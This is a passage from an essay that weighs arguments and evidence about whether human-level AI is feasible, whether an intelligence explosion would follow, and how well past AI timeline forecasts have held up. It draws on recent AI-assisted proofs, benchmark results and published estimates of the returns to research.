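Bostrom's other three routes matter less here because they don't directly produce a human-level machine, though they might help by producing better researchers. Having several routes makes a technical dead end less likely, but it offers little protection against Chalmers's defeaters, because a world war or an economic collapse could stop research on all five routes at once.

### What existing machines add

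When Chalmers wrote in 2010, no machine was close to matching human intelligence, so the argument that one could had to rely on brains and evolution. He thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and he admitted that every approach to AI had proved surprisingly difficult. Researchers can now also use what machines do as evidence.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, tightly limits how far the distribution of prime numbers can stray from a known formula. The proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis.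 Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof.

The proof was joint work. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* account of months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. Alpöge said he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). This is excellent evidence that a machine can contribute to mathematics at the highest level, but weaker evidence that it could have found the proof without him.

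The invariant subspace problem is a better test of what a machine can do alone. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with well-defined lengths and angles) maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself. In December 2026, Anthropic released a counterexample for the standard separable, complex case, so the answer is no. The company credited the result to an internal Claude model, and its researchers confirmed the argument and improved the presentation. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof from scratch, and three separate checkers accepted it (*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026).

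These results don't strictly refute Lucas, whose argument concerns specially constructed statements that a particular machine cannot prove. But they make it hard to see what useful work a machine would be unable to do because it can't prove such statements.

Mathematics is also an unusually favourable field for machines, because a proof checker can establish definitively whether a proof is correct. A teacher or a manager may wait years to learn whether a decision was right, if they ever do. Mathematicians also do more than prove theorems. Alpöge published no human-readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas will take years.

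The best models still make mistakes on simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people can answer in a minute or so, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each question had four versions. The best five models got 96–98% right on a single try. When a correct answer was required on four tries at all four versions, those five averaged 85.8%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

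People are not perfectly reliable either. Individual human testers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, less than the best models scored on a single try. The selection of questions even favoured people, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong and at least three out of four people could answer. They did not give people all sixteen attempts, but someone who was right 90.8% of the time and made errors at random would get all sixteen right only about one time in five. So occasional failures on easy questions do not by themselves show that a machine is below the human level.

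Models and people tend to make errors on different kinds of tasks. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from visual perception, mostly from misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. Human testers did best on the visual questions and worst on mathematics and language, the reverse of the models. More reasoning time helped the models little on visual tasks. Moving Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort raised its score for consistent answers by 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3 on visual ones.

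Other tests suggest that the weakness is widespread. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found that 16% of its 2,876 visual items were failed by all eight models tested, which came from different developers, in all three runs. That result predates the addition of GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) used tasks such as counting the connected shapes in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Developers have since replaced those models, and progress can be quick. Anthropic's Claude Fable improved from 50% to 74% on Kelly and colleagues' strictest measure between versions 5.1 and 5.2.

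These failures matter a great deal for whether existing systems count as human-level, because Bostrom's definition is about doing people's jobs, and a nurse or an electrician who regularly misjudged where things were would soon lose the job. Neither the proofs nor the exam measures a whole job. Kelly and colleagues deliberately restricted their exam to single questions without tools, so it gives little evidence of how a machine would handle a week of work in which the plans kept changing.

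They matter much less for whether human-level machines are possible. The evidence from evolution is among the strongest for sight, since eyes developed in many separate lines of animals and a crow can see well enough to bend a wire into a hook. It is much weaker for advanced mathematics, because only humans are known to have evolved that ability and observer selection could have hidden how improbable that was. Machines can now do advanced mathematics, which fills a gap in the evidence that crows and octopuses could not. They learned it from human writing rather than developing it from nothing, but the argument for feasibility always allowed engineers to copy.

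## Whether machines would go far beyond the human level

A machine that could do most jobs as well as a typical person would still be far short of superintelligence. The classic argument that machines would not stop at the human level is the one I. J. Good published in 1965. In steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
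3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on.
5. So there would be an intelligence explosion, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that Good left the repetition in step 4 unstated. Step 4 is also the weakest step. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the successor designs one only 5% more intelligent, and the gains keep halving. Every machine is better than the one before it, but the total improvement never reaches 22%. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point with their models, in which an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or the machines run short of some other input.

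Good's argument also starts with a machine that already far surpasses everyone, so it gives no reason to think that a human-level machine would lead to an ultraintelligent one.

### From AI to AI++

Chalmers's version, in *The Singularity*, starts lower, with a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, which he calls AI. AI+ is a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that, unless defeaters get in the way:

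1. People will create AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades too.
4. So AI++ will also arrive within centuries.

Defeaters are again things like wars and bans. Because Chalmers allows decades for each step beyond AI, he does not need the climb to be sudden.

He expects AI to lead to AI+ because engineers will probably create AI by an extendible method, one that they can improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents cannot adjust the method to get a child twice as clever. Machine learning looks more promising, since engineers can train a larger network or train it for longer. Brain emulation is less clear, because a perfect copy of an average person is only as intelligent as that person.

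Chalmers relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis to get from AI+ to AI++. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) quotes a later wording, in which an increase of δ in a system's intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10% more intelligent again, and after 50 generations intelligence has risen 117-fold.

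Chalmers offers little evidence for the thesis. He suggests that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained. He adds that the example confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Turing's success might also simply show that his design ability was far above average, in which case it took a large difference in ability to produce the large difference in results.

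These objections seem right. Turing's example doesn't show that gains would stay proportional for even five generations, let alone fifty. The thesis could still be true, but it needs better support.

### Advantages that need no self-improvement

A machine could outperform people without improving its own design at all. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, list several advantages that a digital mind has over a biological one and that grow as computers get better:

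- **Speed.** Existing models can already take in several books in seconds, and faster chips would let a machine think faster too.
- **Memory.** A machine can hold far more in working memory than a person, and models have already memorised large parts of the internet.
- **Copying.** Engineers can duplicate a machine along with everything it has learned. They can also pause it, back it up and move it to a better computer.
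- **Sharing.** Copies can pool what they learn, even by averaging the changes that training makes to each of them. Recordings of another machine's actions are sometimes not enough to learn from, though.

A machine exactly as able as a typical engineer, but running at ten times human speed without rest, would do 42 weeks of work, at 40 hours a week, in a single week. Its owner could also run a thousand more copies as soon as there were computers for them, whereas training another human engineer might take ten years.

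There might be enough computing power to run a great many expert-level systems. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that a single leading developer has enough to run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas leading developers employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's models. Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a given AI task to keep falling at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

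It is less clear that greater numbers can make up for lower ability. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that the standard model of research treats many weak researchers as a substitute for one strong one. The model therefore implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, which Tadepalli finds implausible. Human teams also benefit from members who think differently, and Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much near-identical machines would gain from working together.

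They nevertheless find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level machines, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence. Bostrom's definition makes this less obvious, since it excludes companies and other groups of people. But a group of machines that shares its memories and thinks a thousand times faster than any committee is more like a single mind than a company is. These advantages give good reason to expect AI+ fairly soon after AI. They support AI++ less strongly, because making a mind faster does not necessarily let it understand things that were beyond it, just as a mouse that thought much faster would still not understand calculus.

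### Recalcitrance

Bostrom put the question of further improvement into a formula:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. If both stay constant, intelligence rises by the same amount each year. If the machine does the design work, so that optimization power rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also falls as intelligence rises, growth is hyperbolic.

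Bostrom gives an example in which the makers' own efforts had been doubling a system's intelligence every 18 months. His figures work out if the machine then starts to help, at first contributes as much effort as its makers do, and contributes more as it improves. With x as its intelligence relative to that starting point, and time in months,

dx/dt = (ln 2 / 18) · x · (1 + x)

In the equation, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold just before month 18, and becomes infinite at month 18. The first x comes from the assumption that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, and the second comes from the machine's growing contribution.

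Bostrom based that assumption on the history of computing. If roughly constant effort had doubled computers' abilities every 18 months, each further unit of ability must have become easier to add. Thorstad replies that effort was far from constant, since keeping Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 took an eighteenfold increase in research effort. He also denies that a computer with twice as many transistors is twice as intelligent.

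The rise in effort weakens Bostrom's model less than it seems to. Transistor counts doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, so by the end engineers were adding transistors about three million times as fast as at the start. They used 18 times the effort, so each unit of effort added roughly 165,000 times as many transistors. The effort needed per transistor therefore fell nearly as fast as Bostrom assumed. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, his equation would still give hyperbolic growth.

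The disagreement is about whether intelligence grows as fast as hardware does, and Thorstad's case that it does not is much the stronger. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Bostrom had other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Engineers might simplify the first brain emulation so that it ran faster, give a machine a whole library to read, or buy it more hardware. Thorstad accepts that all of these could happen but says they give reason to expect only a burst of easy improvement. He also points out that Bostrom expected diminishing returns from refining emulations. Bostrom also suggested that a single missing insight might separate a mediocre program from a superintelligent one, or that a machine might improve much faster once its general reasoning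 became good enough to apply to its own design. Thorstad objects that Bostrom offers no evidence for either. Both possibilities are worth worrying about, but it's hard to say how likely they are.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to compare such views without just asserting that recalcitrance is high or low. He asked how much further a system improves when it reinvests its gains in improving itself, and used the first nuclear reactor as an illustration.

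In a nuclear reactor, a neutron splits an atom, which releases more neutrons that may split more atoms. Each neutron leads to an average of k new neutrons. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago raised k to 1.0006. The neutron count doubled every two minutes and had grown about 16,000-fold when they shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

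The growth was slow enough to control only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the other neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a chain reaction thus depends on both the gain per round and how long each round takes. Yudkowsky stresses that he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium is not intelligent.

He describes three positions on the equivalent of k for machine intelligence. If it is well below 1, even millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one, because the easy discoveries are gone. If it is slightly above 1, machines gradually raise the growth rate of the whole economy, a view he attributes to Hanson. If it is far above 1 and the rounds are short, a single system could far surpass everyone else.

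Yudkowsky favours the last position, partly on evidence from human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he infers that substantial gains in intelligence did not become drastically harder. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, as a machine could.

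He calls this summary of evolution "incredibly oversimplified", and it covers only the stretch below the human level. The point about reinvestment is more persuasive because it identifies a real difference between machines and every earlier inventor. But that point doesn't give a value for k, and Yudkowsky thought nobody understood intelligence well enough to calculate one.

### The feedback in numbers

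Economists have since tried to measure a similar quantity, the returns to research, or r. This is the number of times a technology doubles in quality when the total research effort spent on it doubles. For AI software, quality usually means efficiency, or how much useful work a model does with a given amount of computing power.

Let C be all the research done so far and S the efficiency of the software, so that S = C^r in suitable units. If machines do all the research and the stock of chips is fixed, twice the efficiency means twice as many machine researchers. Research then accumulates at a rate proportional to S:

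dC/dt = C^r

The time it takes to go from C to 2C is proportional to C^(1−r), so each doubling of research takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. That is 0.87 times as long if r is 1.2, and 1.23 times if r is 0.7.

The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings | Gain in software efficiency |
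|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 28 months | 30 years | 128-fold |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 12 months | 10 years | 1,024-fold |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 7 months | 5.8 years | 4,096-fold |
| 1.9 | 0.54 | 1 month | 2.2 years | 524,288-fold |

When r is above 1, the doubling times add up to a finite total (7.7 years for an r of 1.2), so the formula reaches infinity, as the hyperbola for economic output does. When r is below 1, progress slows but does not stop. Even at 0.7, machines working alone on a fixed set of chips would make their software 128 times more efficient in 30 years. So an r below 1 rules out this kind of explosion, but it doesn't show that machines would stay near the human level. Chalmers could accept an r below 1, because he allows decades for each step.

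### Estimates of the returns to research

If software efficiency has been doubling more often than research effort, r is above 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) took this approach in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* and put r between 1 and 4. Later estimates include those in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Ege Erdil and colleagues had estimated r for computer chess in 2024. Tadepalli compares all these estimates with his own.

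| Estimate | Type of software | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Language models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several types | – | 1–4 |

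Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1. The data are also poor. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers in each field as a stand-in for research effort. That measure leaves out ideas from outside the field. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique that owes a lot to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think that including outside research might raise r, since academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies.

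Software progress is no easier to measure. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of the yearly improvement in training efficiency, ranging from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold when every part of the process is included. Tadepalli estimates that research effort, measured by staff at leading companies, has grown about 2.4-fold a year. If research effort grew at that rate, r is about 0.5 on the lowest estimate of progress and about 2.7 on the highest.

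Tadepalli's model adds a second condition for an explosion. Machines have to become more efficient at the research tasks they can already do, and also keep taking over tasks that only people could do. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks limit progress. If machines take over more tasks without becoming more efficient, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more work. Tadepalli finds that machines probably take over new tasks fast enough, with an estimated return of 3.45 against a threshold of 1, but that whether efficiency improves fast enough could go either way. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations.

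He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for uncertain inputs. His simulations are more useful for showing what matters most. None of those with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those with the fastest fifth did.

Chan and colleagues conclude from Ho and Whitfill's estimates that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion. They calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else got in the way, fully automating AI research would make progress ten times faster within about 18 months. Chan's coauthors include Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage listed among the doubters in 2015.

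### Computing power for experiments

Many things could prevent machines from going far beyond the human level. For example, AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a million machine researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would each have very little of it.

Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for about two thirds of what AI companies spend on research. In a common economic model where each input matters in proportion to its share of spending, doubling the number of researchers without adding chips multiplies research output by only 2^(1/3), a 26% increase. This cuts the effective value of r to a third. Their estimate of 1.89 for language models becomes 0.63, and all their other estimates fall below 1.

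Counting computing power as a research input also lowers the estimate of r, even before any such cut. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's computing budget has grown much faster than its staff. If research effort is a weighted average of the two, their figures give an r of about 0.96 for language models, roughly half what they got by counting papers.

Whether computing power would hold machines back depends on how easily better thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* In their baseline estimate, researchers could substitute for computing power quite easily, which would allow an intelligence explosion. But Chan and colleagues report that the same limited evidence points against an explosion if experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues, who include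 both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Some improvements can be tested on small models with little compute, and better researchers might learn more from small tests. But a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. This looks like the most serious objection to a software explosion, because a plausible adjustment for it would push nearly every estimate of r below the threshold of 1 that an explosion requires.

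### The time each round takes

Even with a high r, machines cannot improve themselves faster than they can build their successors. Ord calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the generation time, and he shows that improvement cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every generation takes three months, even huge and growing gains per generation produce only very fast growth.

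The largest training runs can take three months or more. Suppose three months is a hard minimum and the first doubling takes a year. With an r of 1.2, the minimum starts to matter only after ten doublings of research, when software is 4,096 times more efficient. With an r of 1.9, the fourth doubling would take less than two months. Long training runs therefore matter most in the scenarios that look most explosive. Developers can partly get around this limit by improving a model after its main training run or by making training more efficient.

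Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. If A grows at a rate of A·ln A and starts at 2, it is about 7 after one unit of time, 170 after two and 1.1 million after three, but it is always finite. The usual models exclude this possibility because in them growth depends on a fixed power of A.

Progress might also come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that needs two kinds of computation, only one of which machines are good at reducing. If the two start out equal, eliminating that one makes the system only twice as efficient. Some software also has a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can at most double its speed.

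People who expect an explosion often expect a limited one. Davidson and Houlden guess that software improvements alone have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into the same period. Even three years of progress starting from a human-level machine could matter enormously, but it would be very different from the endless acceleration in the formula.

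### Thorstad's wider case

Thorstad argues against the view that machines will improve at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. This is a stronger claim than Davidson and Houlden's. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he thinks the claim that such growth would follow is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence.

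He argues that ideas get harder to find in almost every field. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s it led to less than one. He says machine researchers would not help with this, because the difficulty lies in the problem and not in whoever works on it.

r already accounts for the fact that research problems get harder. An r of 1.2 means that software improves fast enough to supply the extra researchers that harder problems require. Thorstad cites chips as a case of falling research productivity, but they went through about 21 doublings while research effort doubled about four times, which gives an r of around 5. Ideas for better chips got much harder to find, but chips improved far more than enough to compensate. Chips were not doing the research, so this did not cause an explosion.

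Thorstad also expects bottlenecks and physical limits to slow machines down. Transistors are only about ten times the diameter of an atom, and chip factories cost billions of dollars. A software explosion would not need better chips, though, so the end of Moore's law threatens it less than it threatens Bostrom's original argument. Physical limits must eventually stop any growth, but Ord notes that this might happen only after machines have improved by many orders of magnitude. Thorstad gives no reason to think that the limit is near the human level, and Genewein and colleagues consider that unlikely, at least for groups of machines.

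His most interesting objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have produced roughly linear improvements in performance. If machine intelligence works the same way, software that is a thousand times more efficient might be only a little more intelligent.

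Whether growth looks linear or exponential depends on the scale, however. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and a player rated 400 points higher is expected to score about ten times as many points as the opponent, whether the two are amateurs or champions. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds against a fixed opponent. Intelligence has no natural unit, so it is hard to say what linear growth in it would mean, and predictions of exponential growth have the same problem. Ho and Whitfill ask whether being twice as smart is as good as having twice as many researchers, but they have very little data to answer the question.

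The main gap between the estimates of r and Good's argument is that Good was writing about machines that become more intelligent, while the estimates mostly measure how efficiently machines can do a given task. Ord says the models describe an explosion in labour rather than intelligence. He regards the models as something of a lower bound, since the machines could also work on making themselves more intelligent whenever that was more productive.

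It is uncertain how well machines could keep improving once they had passed the best people. Human writing can teach a machine to reason roughly as people do, but people may struggle to provide useful examples for a machine that is better than they are. The game-playing program AlphaZero avoided this problem by playing against itself, which worked because the rules of each game determine who has won. It reached a superhuman level at chess, shogi and Go without any change to its basic design. Mathematics, programming and parts of AI research also have reliable tests, but in biology a machine may have to wait for a slow and expensive experiment. Genewein and colleagues suggest that self-improvement could stall or go wrong if good feedback does not become available as quickly as the machines improve.

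### What the estimates rest on

The estimates of r all rely on paper counts, staff numbers, computing budgets and benchmark scores rather than world output. They therefore don't depend on the history of economic growth, but they still depend on trends fitted to other data.

The estimates also have to be extrapolated a long way. Ho and Whitfill point out that economists designed the underlying model for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. In a software explosion, that number would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. Taken literally, the model implies that a large enough group of researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes.

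They think experiments would now be more useful than further analysis of the same data. An AI company could give its researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much each group improved the software. It could also test whether improvements found on small models still work on large ones, although only a few companies could afford to test this at the largest scale.

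## What the record of AI predictions supports

The arguments from brains, evolution and self-improvement give little idea of when human-level machines will arrive. Researchers have been predicting arrival dates since the first computers, and many of those dates have passed. Sceptics often cite this record as a reason to dismiss new forecasts.

### Early promises and two winters

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) traces dated forecasts back to Alan Turing, who estimated in 1950 that by 2000 a machine would pass for a person 30% of the time in a typed conversation. In 1956, ten scientists met at Dartmouth College for the workshop that many regard as the start of AI research. Their proposal was based on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. It gave no date for a human-level machine,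 but it predicted "a significant advance" on problems such as language and self-improvement after one summer's work. Herbert Simon, who took part in the workshop, went further in 1965, writing that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

The early programs worked on small problems and failed on larger ones. Bostrom describes a program that searches for a proof by trying every sequence of lines drawn from five axioms. A five-line proof takes at most 5⁵, or 3,125, attempts, but a fifty-line proof could take 5⁵⁰, or about 9 × 10³⁴. By the mid-1970s, funders had noticed such problems and cut their support, leading to a period now called the first AI winter. Funding returned in the early 1980s, when Japan launched a large national project and companies built hundreds of expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. Small expert systems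 were of little use, and large ones were expensive to keep up to date. A second winter began in the late 1980s.

Bostrom observes that people in the 1940s often expected human-level machines in about twenty years, and that the expected date has since receded by one year per year. He thinks twenty years is convenient for forecasters because it is close enough to attract attention but leaves time for breakthroughs nobody can yet describe. The forecaster may also have retired before anyone can check the prediction.

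Researchers answering polls have been more cautious. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports two early polls. In 1972, Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build a computer with adult human intelligence. 1% said ten years, 17% said twenty, and 25% said more than fifty. At a Dartmouth anniversary conference in 2006, 123 people were asked when machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. About 7% expected this within 25 years, 41% said it would take more than 50, and another 41% said it would never happen. So the twenty-year forecast may be typical of people who make public predictions but not of the whole field.

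### Counting the predictions

Armstrong and Sotala tried to measure how good the forecasts were. Their collection had 257 predictions about AI, made from 1950 onwards, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the year with a 50% probability if the forecaster gave one.

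They had theoretical reasons to expect poor predictions. Experts tend to judge well when they face the same task repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, but nobody forecasting the first human-level machine has had such practice. It is also much easier to predict how long routine work will take than when someone will have a new idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, and they thought its age hinted that a proof was probably not close. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved it fourteen years later, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof.

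The dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between forecasts were common. Armstrong and Sotala attributed 62 predictions to experts and 33 to non-experts. AI was expected 16 to 25 years away in 21 of the expert predictions and 13 of the non-expert ones. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting AI, and that new forecasts looked just like old ones that had failed. They found little support for the idea that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save their own lives, since only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

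The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column recording how each prediction was justified, which had "expert authority" as one option. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and three others appeared in both groups because they had explained their reasoning on some occasions and not on others. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and attributed the error to a misunderstanding about the coding.

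Armstrong then compared four groups of forecasters. In the table, AGI researchers are those who work directly on artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with abilities as broad as a person's.

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

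The groups clearly differ, although some contain very few people. The difference doesn't show which group is right. People who expect AI soon are more likely to choose to work on general intelligence, so AGI researchers' optimism may have led them into the field as much as their expertise made them optimistic.

The *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* from AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's correction, leaves out duplicates, survey results and some entries collected in a biased way, which reduces the 95 predictions to 65. Forecasters before and after 2000 predicted AI about equally far in the future, which fits Bostrom's remark about the receding date. But most of these predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so there had been little time for the pattern to change. All six forecasts from before 1980 were more optimistic than the median of 30 years, which would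 happen by chance only one time in 64.

Public predictions are a biased sample. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute pointed out that people who think AI is imminent have more reason to say so publicly. AI Impacts found that survey respondents gave dates roughly a decade later than similar people did in public statements.

The resemblance between failed predictions and those still pending in 2012 is also weaker evidence than it seems. A prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had already passed. A 1970 prediction of machine intelligence within twenty years had failed by then, but the same prediction made in 2005 could not fail until 2025. The resemblance shows that forecasters had not changed their habits, but it does not show that the later forecasts would also be wrong.

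### What a missed date implies

The failure of past forecasts does not show that human-level machines will never arrive. Bostrom replies that progress was slow because the technical difficulties were greater than the pioneers foresaw. This leaves open how great those difficulties are and how much of the work remains.

Suppose someone in 1956 considered four possibilities equally likely: human-level machines would arrive by 2000, between 2001 and 2050, between 2051 and 2100, or after 2100, if at all. When 2000 passes without such machines, the first possibility is ruled out and the probability of each of the others rises from a quarter to a third. The missed date therefore makes arrival between 2001 and 2050 more likely, even though it also raises the chance that the machines will arrive after 2100 or never.

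The forecasters' failures are a reason to trust the next forecast less, but they don't justify confidence in a later date. Armstrong and Sotala rightly recommended much more uncertainty about every date.

Critics of AI have made bad predictions too. In the 1950s and 1960s, they often claimed that no machine could ever do some particular thing, and researchers responded by building programs that did it on a small scale. The Logic Theorist, for example, refuted the claim that machines could only deal with numbers. It proved most of the theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work on the logical foundations of mathematics, and proved one of them more elegantly than the book does.

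Go is a more recent example of a careful forecast that underestimated machines. In 2014, Bostrom extrapolated that Go programs would take about a decade to reach the world champion's level, but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol two years later. DeepMind had combined the older search method with deep neural networks, and progress with the older methods was a poor guide to what the combination could do.

Comparing the number of failed "never" claims with the number of failed promises would be misleading, because a claim that machines will never do something can be proven wrong but not right, while a dated promise can be proven either. All resolved "never" claims will therefore be failures, even if most "never" claims are true. Success at one task can also show less about a machine's general intelligence than people expected. Many had assumed that a program would need general intelligence to play chess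 at grandmaster level, but a special-purpose algorithm was enough.

### Laplace's rule

The long wait can be turned into a probability without asking anyone's opinion. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for events about which one knows only how often they have happened so far. Treat each year of AI research as a trial with the same unknown chance p of producing a human-level machine, and start by treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n years of failure, the chance that the next year also fails is

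(n + 1) / (n + 2)

To find the chance of failing for m more years, multiply m such fractions together. Nearly everything cancels, which leaves (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). The chance of at least one success in those years is therefore

m / (n + m + 1)

When Bostrom's book appeared in 2014, 58 years had passed since the Dartmouth workshop, and 36 remained until 2050. The chance of success by 2050 was then 36/95, or 38%.

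The rule also implies that the wait until success is more likely than not is always slightly longer than the field's age. In 2014 the wait was 59 years, which put the date at 2073. Each further year of failure pushes that date two years later, so it recedes even faster than the one Bostrom complained about.

Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) works through this calculation and its flaws. The rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Nobody should have believed those odds in 1956, since ambitious research projects rarely succeed right away. The early estimates also depend on the arbitrary choice to count each year as one trial. If each month counts as a trial, the chance of success within ten years rises to 99%.

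The choice of unit hardly affects the estimate for 2050, which is still 38% if one counts in months instead of years. The starting date matters far more. If serious work on human-level AI began only in 2000, the 2014 estimate of the chance of success by 2050 rises to 36/51, or 71%.

### A lower starting probability

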